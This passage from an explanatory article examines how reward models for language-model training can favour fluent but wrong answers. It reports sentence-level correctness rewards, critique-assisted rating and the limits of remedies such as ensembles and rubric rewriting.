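Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to follow the same two steps, but it was still poor at finding errors. Its F1 score for incorrect sentences, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong, was 0.34 out of 1. A reward model trained on the same correctness labels without the intermediate steps scored 0.32, and one trained only on whole answers scored 0.26.

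They then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with this correctness reward, with an ordinary preference reward, and with both. GPT-4.1 graded the results on 94 difficult search questions and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset.

| Reward | Search: fully correct answers | Search: correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
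| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Correctness only | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The combination did best on every measure, and GPT-4.1 rated its answers the most useful. The tests were small, so some of its lead over the single rewards could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is itself a judge, but for the search questions it was given examples of wrong answers with the mistakes marked, so these grades measure correctness more closely than most results for other remedies do. The questions covered everyday knowledge, not scientific reasoning.

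The labels took a lot of work to collect. Annotators assessed 93,322 sentences in two stages, and about 87% were correct, so most of the effort went into confirming correct sentences.

A model-written critique could direct raters to the likely errors. In the estimate of the Earth's temperature, for example, it could point out that sunlight does not strike the whole lit half of the globe at full intensity. A rater can check that objection much faster than they could find the mistake unaided.

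But critiques can also mislead raters, and the danger grows as the policy improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 30% of the policy's answers are wrong, 63% of the critic's objections are to wrong answers. If only 5% are wrong, that share falls to 17%, and a rater who always followed the critic would reject almost five right answers for each wrong one. Raters therefore need enough time and knowledge to reject a bad objection. A critic trained from the same model as the policy may also miss the errors the policy is most likely to make.

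### Which remedies bring the reward closer to the truth?

In the earlier example, 70% of raters choose a fluent wrong answer. Five reward models trained on those choices would all score that answer about 0.85 higher than the right one, so even the most cautious combination of their scores would still rank it higher. Reweighting would change how much the comparison counts, but 70% of raters would still prefer the wrong answer. If a rubric overrated the wrong answer in the same way, random dropout would not change that answer's average lead. These remedies can delay the decline in quality, and ensembles also correct random errors, but none corrects a mistake that the judges share.

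Whether removing bias from a reward model helps depends on why the raters preferred a wrong answer. If they chose it for its length or confident tone, editing the reward model to ignore those features could correct the error. The edit would do nothing if they believed the answer's false chemistry. Rewriting the rubric can help in that case, provided that the person or model rewriting it knows the correct chemistry.

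Expert raters, or raters with time to consult good sources, can make further optimisation favour the right answer instead of the wrong one. Stronger verifiers and a heavily weighted check of the final answer also make the reward match correctness more closely, but only where the verifier or the reference answer is right.

Wen and colleagues could reward actual correctness because their questions had known answers. A new hypothesis about a drug target has no known answer, so a developer would have to pay for the best judgement available and keep checking that judgement against experimental results as they came in.
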